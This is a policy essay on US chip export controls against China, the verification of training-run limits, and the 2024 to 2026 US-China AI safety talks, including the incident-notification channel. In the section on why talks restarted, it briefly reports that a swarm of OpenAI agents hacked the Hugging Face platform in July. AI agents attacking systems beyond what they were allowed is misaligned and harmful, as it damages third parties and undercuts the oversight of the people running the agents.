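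If the controls were the main reason for self-reliance, relaxing them should have slowed it. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Beijing held the imports back until July, when it prepared to allow limited purchases. Feng (2026) writes in *Game-changer?* that these were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

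AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Later that month, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

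An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was evidently willing to give up a great deal of computing power for self-reliance. But it hasn't turned away every American chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia model that US rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion.

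Sam Bresnick works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre that Triolo blames for the controls. He argues that Beijing will fund domestic chips whatever Washington does, because it knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time. In his view, temporarily easing the controls only gives Chinese companies foreign chips on top of the domestic ones, and some of the resulting models end up with the Chinese military.

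The H200 episode supports Bresnick's view of Beijing's motives, though so far Beijing has admitted fewer foreign chips than he feared. It is awkward for the critics because, although the controls may well have sped up self-reliance, removing them would not necessarily slow it down. Triolo could fairly reply that a capped, case-by-case offer, which the next president might withdraw, was never going to change Beijing's plans. But Washington would find it hard to make a more dependable offer while Congress is trying to limit the sales any president can approve.

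### What DeepSeek shows

People on both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025 at a much lower reported cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats DeepSeek as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers can make up for missing hardware with better algorithms.

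DeepSeek did have good hardware, though. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US limits. According to Epoch, when DeepSeek tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia. Another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, has since released a model trained on domestic chips.

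Whether the controls have worked depends on their goal. They have not stopped China from building strong models, but they do limit how much compute Chinese developers have, as Chatham House accepts. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips. American companies can also copy its methods and apply them with far more hardware.

Better algorithms are also a problem for treaties. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, a fixed limit on the compute used in a training run will allow more capable models each year.

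### Who would know where the chips are?

To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors could use sales records, location checks and visits to data centres.

Sales records show how many chips were sold and who first bought them. Location checks show whether the chips have moved since. In one proposed method, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is near Kuala Lumpur, that is enough to show that a chip sold there isn't in Shanghai. Inspectors at a data centre can count the machines and examine records of what they ran. But inspectors who find 30,000 chips at a declared site learn little about undeclared sites unless they have a reliable national total to compare that number with.

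Biden's order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, for example, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish a run of that size in 90 days.

If the chips were American, there would be records of them outside China. TSMC knows how many it made, Nvidia which companies it supplied, and the Commerce Department which sales it licensed. An internet company with 10,000 approved H200s would need to pool them with two or three others to reach 32,000. The records have gaps, because smugglers buy through front companies. CSIS cites three men charged in Singapore over servers worth $390 million that ended up in Malaysia, though in that case investigators had an original sale to work back to.

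If the chips were Chinese, Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese government would know where they were, while Washington would have to estimate. Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the run would take some 64,000 of them, assuming they worked as efficiently. Huawei's 2026 output is nominally enough for 27 such runs at once. The true number is lower because half of the chips are the 950PR, which Huawei designed for running finished models, but Huawei could still make far more chips than a cheat would need, even if it is far behind Nvidia. An error of 4 per cent in an outsider's estimate of Huawei's output would be enough to hide the whole run.

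Outsiders can estimate Huawei's output partly because it still uses foreign parts. Epoch based its estimate on memory makers' capacity, a teardown of a Huawei chip, and the monthly revenues of two distributors accused of smuggling, though it calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. Some of these clues will disappear as Huawei replaces foreign parts. CSIS says US and allied chip and equipment makers are reportedly less able to track China's chip industry now that they sell less there.

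Sales records would therefore lose the most value if China made its own chips. Location checks would also become less useful, because they need the manufacturer's help. Congress could require that help from Nvidia under the Chip Security Act, but it can't require it from Huawei. Beijing also has reason to see location checks as spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking.

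Chinese self-reliance in chips would weaken inspection less than other methods of verification. An inspector can count Huawei's machines as easily as Nvidia's, and a site that needs twice as many chips is harder to conceal. But inspectors can only enter if Beijing lets them in, whoever made the chips.

The November rule could make China's AI development easier or harder for Washington to monitor. It requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a US licence before they supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The applications could show Washington which Chinese companies want large amounts of compute. But if it refuses most of them, those companies will do more of their training in China, where Washington sees much less.

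Defenders of the controls can reply that selling freely to China would give Washington a better count of China's chips, but China would have far more of them, and sales records don't show how buyers use them. Having fewer chips also limits how many secret runs China could carry out. This is a strong argument for restricting chips if no agreement is coming. It is weaker if an agreement is coming, because each government would need to be confident that it knew how many chips the other had, even if the number was small.

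The critics' case implies this argument about verification, but Triolo, Weiss and Hass don't spell it out in the work discussed above. Triolo comes closest when he worries that neither government will know how near the other is to AGI, but he is thinking of secretive companies. Hass is concerned with what Washington can threaten to cut off, rather than with its ability to count China's chips. Beijing would also have to check American chips, which are far more numerous, and making its own would not help it do that.

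### Could self-reliance make Beijing more open?

China's dependence on foreign technology also gives it a reason for secrecy. A full list of its AI chips today would expose smuggled memory, shell companies and rented data centres abroad, and Washington could use the list to block them. If China made everything itself, it could disclose its totals without that risk. Huawei already announces its AI chips years ahead, including one planned for 2029, although a company may do this to attract customers, and a product plan doesn't show where the chips go.

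Beijing would still have military reasons to hide some data centres, as Washington does. The argument also only works once China no longer needs foreign suppliers, which is unlikely before 2030 on Epoch's forecasts for memory and lithography. Until then, Beijing will probably have a growing number of chips that Washington can't count, and foreign sources it still wants to protect.

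## Have the controls kept Beijing from cooperating on AI safety?

The controls have not kept Beijing from talking to Washington about AI safety, or from making agreements that require little of it. Since 2024, while the controls were in force, the two governments have produced two statements on military AI, an official dialogue and a plan to warn each other of serious incidents. They haven't yet negotiated limits that either side could check, so nobody knows whether the controls would stop Beijing from accepting them.

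### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened the controls to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800. They ended without a joint statement or a shared project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to the chip controls, while the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI.

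The Geneva meeting fits the critics' argument better than any later one. But Geopolitechs suggests that the two sides' different aims also explain why so little came of it. Beijing mainly wanted to use the talks to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers. Both sides still called the meeting constructive and showed interest in continuing.

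In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing agreed without getting any relief from the export controls, which Washington tightened again within weeks. The statement of principle required little of China, but Beijing could have withheld its agreement in protest, much as it had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

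The two governments didn't agree to resume official AI talks until May 2026. Washington was at least partly responsible for the delay. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and focused on chip controls and compute in its dealings with Beijing on AI. This suggests a milder version of the critics' case, in which the chip dispute takes up time and attention that officials might have given to safety.

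### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, but committed to nothing beyond talks. Washington had opened the way to H200 sales in January but was still blocking sales of more advanced chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the summit, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as its own industry grew. If that's right, China's growing self-reliance made the talks easier to start, the opposite of what the critics would expect.

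Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had still signed nothing by 19 September. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

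Beijing accepted within the week, during Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. It also said that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text just says "AI".

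So Beijing agreed to incident notification while chips were explicitly excluded from negotiation. The channel may not work, however. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Earlier crisis lines between the two countries also have a patchy record. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Distrust probably matters more when an official has to decide whether to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure than when leaders announce a channel.

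At the September summit, the United States was more visibly reluctant than China. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In a statement quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi gave up nothing by making his appeal, and it doesn't show that he would let inspectors into Chinese data centres. But it is hard to blame the export controls for Beijing's refusal of limits that Washington wasn't offering.

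On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to chips. Beijing condemned the move and promised "necessary measures", but the summit went ahead. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him applying this to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major" operations at another. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

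Trump separately told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Shenzhen pledge is broader but vaguer than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and both are only statements of principle.

Xi also had reason not to let the new rules spoil the meeting. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes as a chance for him to show that he could sustain engagement with Washington. The rules may still have done damage that neither leader wanted to reveal there.

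Officials may have begun the dialogue in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says that the teams discussed AI on 20 September, and both governments called a November round the "next" exchange. Bessent said in a speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release at the November round, which would be technical exchange. As of 17 November, the round was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and it is unclear whether it took place that month.

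### How Chinese officials and scholars connect chips with safety

Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become a tool of containment, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sees the same worry in Xi's remark. Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and she thinks they fear that it will use AI safety the same way.

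Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the connection more directly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that progress in official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that one way to build it would be to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a much smaller request than Triolo's, since Washington could keep its existing controls and change only the timing of new ones. Ten weeks after the article appeared, Washington did what Xiao had advised against, with no obvious effect on the Shenzhen meeting.

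Xiao also criticises Beijing for having called for substantive technical talks without publicly setting out an agenda, which left Washington to shape most of it. Some of the limits on the dialogue therefore have little to do with chips. Researchers from the two countries also have fewer chances to meet, and Xiao wants them to be able to take part without fearing trouble over future travel or academic exchanges. These obstacles affect technical exchange more directly than the chip controls do.

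Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require strategic trust, because it is based on vulnerabilities both countries recognise. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points between agencies. So, like MacCarthy and Schonander, both scholars think modest steps can go ahead despite the rivalry. Neither Sun nor Xiao discusses whether Beijing would open its data centres to inspectors while the controls last.

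Chinese scholars at such institutes know that American officials read their work, and they have an interest in presenting the restrictions as harmful. Even so, their complaints are consistent with what Chinese diplomats said in Geneva. Beijing probably does suspect Washington's motives, but so far it has not refused to talk.

### Does an American lead bring Beijing to the table?

Defenders of the controls, unlike the critics, think that restricting chips makes cooperation more likely. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants maximum pressure alongside a narrow dialogue, believes Beijing sees Washington's interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. According to the news site Domino Theory, he thinks a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Bessent said in May that he doubted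 the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

In May, Anthropic argued in a policy memo, summarised by Domino Theory, that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly and would spend less time making them safe. Both governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Together these claims make a serious case. A country that is behind has good reason to want information about the leader's models and restraint in how the leader uses them. The leader can spend a few months on testing without losing its lead, and Chinese developers' shortage of compute helps preserve that lead. If Washington gave it up to improve relations, China might be a friendlier rival, but the race might also be closer and leave less time for caution.

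In a Substack post replying to the memo, Triolo objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how deeper safety engagement could survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". He also thought that publicly portraying Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks harder.

The dialogue has continued despite a good deal of that since. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but less than three weeks later it agreed to the incident channel. This counts against Triolo's prediction if the test is whether the two sides keep talking. It is weaker evidence about deeper engagement, because they haven't attempted much of it.

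But the record also poses a problem for the leverage argument. Although a lead can give a government time to be cautious, the government may prefer to use that time to extend the lead. In May, Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that it was hard to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing. In September, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

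Washington also has not used the controls to bargain in the usual sense. It kept them out of the September talks and has not publicly won a commitment that requires Beijing to give up anything significant. Anthropic could reasonably reply that things would be worse with a smaller US lead, since an administration that resists guardrails when it is ahead would be unlikely to welcome them if the two countries were level, though nobody can test that directly. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in their having fewer chips.

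### Trading chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening US chip export controls in return for an AI safety pact. According to Domino Theory, he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and had not prevented China from building powerful AI, so the United States should be open to compromising on them.

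Two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment reject trading chip relief for cooperation on AI safety, although both favour talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says any such deal should fail in 2026 as it did in 2024, and prefers a narrow conversation about testing for extreme risks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that making AI safe is a changing technical problem that takes sustained effort, and that a government that took it on as a half-hearted concession would do it badly. If chip relief is all that Chinese officials want, Sheehan would walk away.

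Sheehan's objection is convincing for the everyday work of testing and fixing models, because outsiders can't easily judge that work. It is less convincing for a limit on the size of training runs. If inspectors could check such a limit, it wouldn't matter much whether Beijing accepted it out of concern about AI or to get chips. Governments have often traded concessions in arms control without sharing each other's motives. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, so this kind of trade is a question for later.

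Mallaby's proposal has practical problems too. Beijing could stop complying with a safety pledge after Washington had delivered chips it couldn't take back. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in stages, after each round of inspections. But Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests that it would want better chips, and Congress may soon bar the president from offering them. China's interest in American chips will also probably fall as its own industry improves.

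### Why did the talks restart in 2026?

Washington's easing of the controls in January may have improved the mood, but there is little sign that it did more. The critics could argue that it caused the talks to resume, since the new dialogue followed the H200 rule by four months. But Beijing held back the imports until July, which would be odd if the offer had won it over, and it kept talking after Washington tightened the rules in November.

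China's power over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, explains more. Beijing restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) recounts. Beijing announced wider restrictions that October, shortly after Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Both governments then suspended those measures for a year. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate, and the two leaders extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

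Washington therefore had a strong economic reason to keep meeting Beijing, whatever it thought about AI. Bessent and He took up AI in the trade talks they were already holding. But rare earths better explain why the summits happened than why AI was on the agenda, and they didn't deter Washington from tightening the chip rules just before Shenzhen.

Alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model best explains the subject of the talks. The company announced the model in April, and by 6 May The Wall Street Journal was reporting that the two governments were considering a dialogue. Bessent announced on CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking, and he mentioned the model's sudden jump in ability in the same interview. He said they would discuss how to keep such models away from non-state actors, whose use of them both governments had reason to fear.

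China had also become more receptive. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Xiao says that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. Two months later, the governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents. The timing doesn't prove that the hack caused the agreement, but the hack fits the timing better than any change in chip policy does.

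Fear of AI-enabled attacks doesn't necessarily make Washington more willing to relax the controls. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent defended the chip restrictions and said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.
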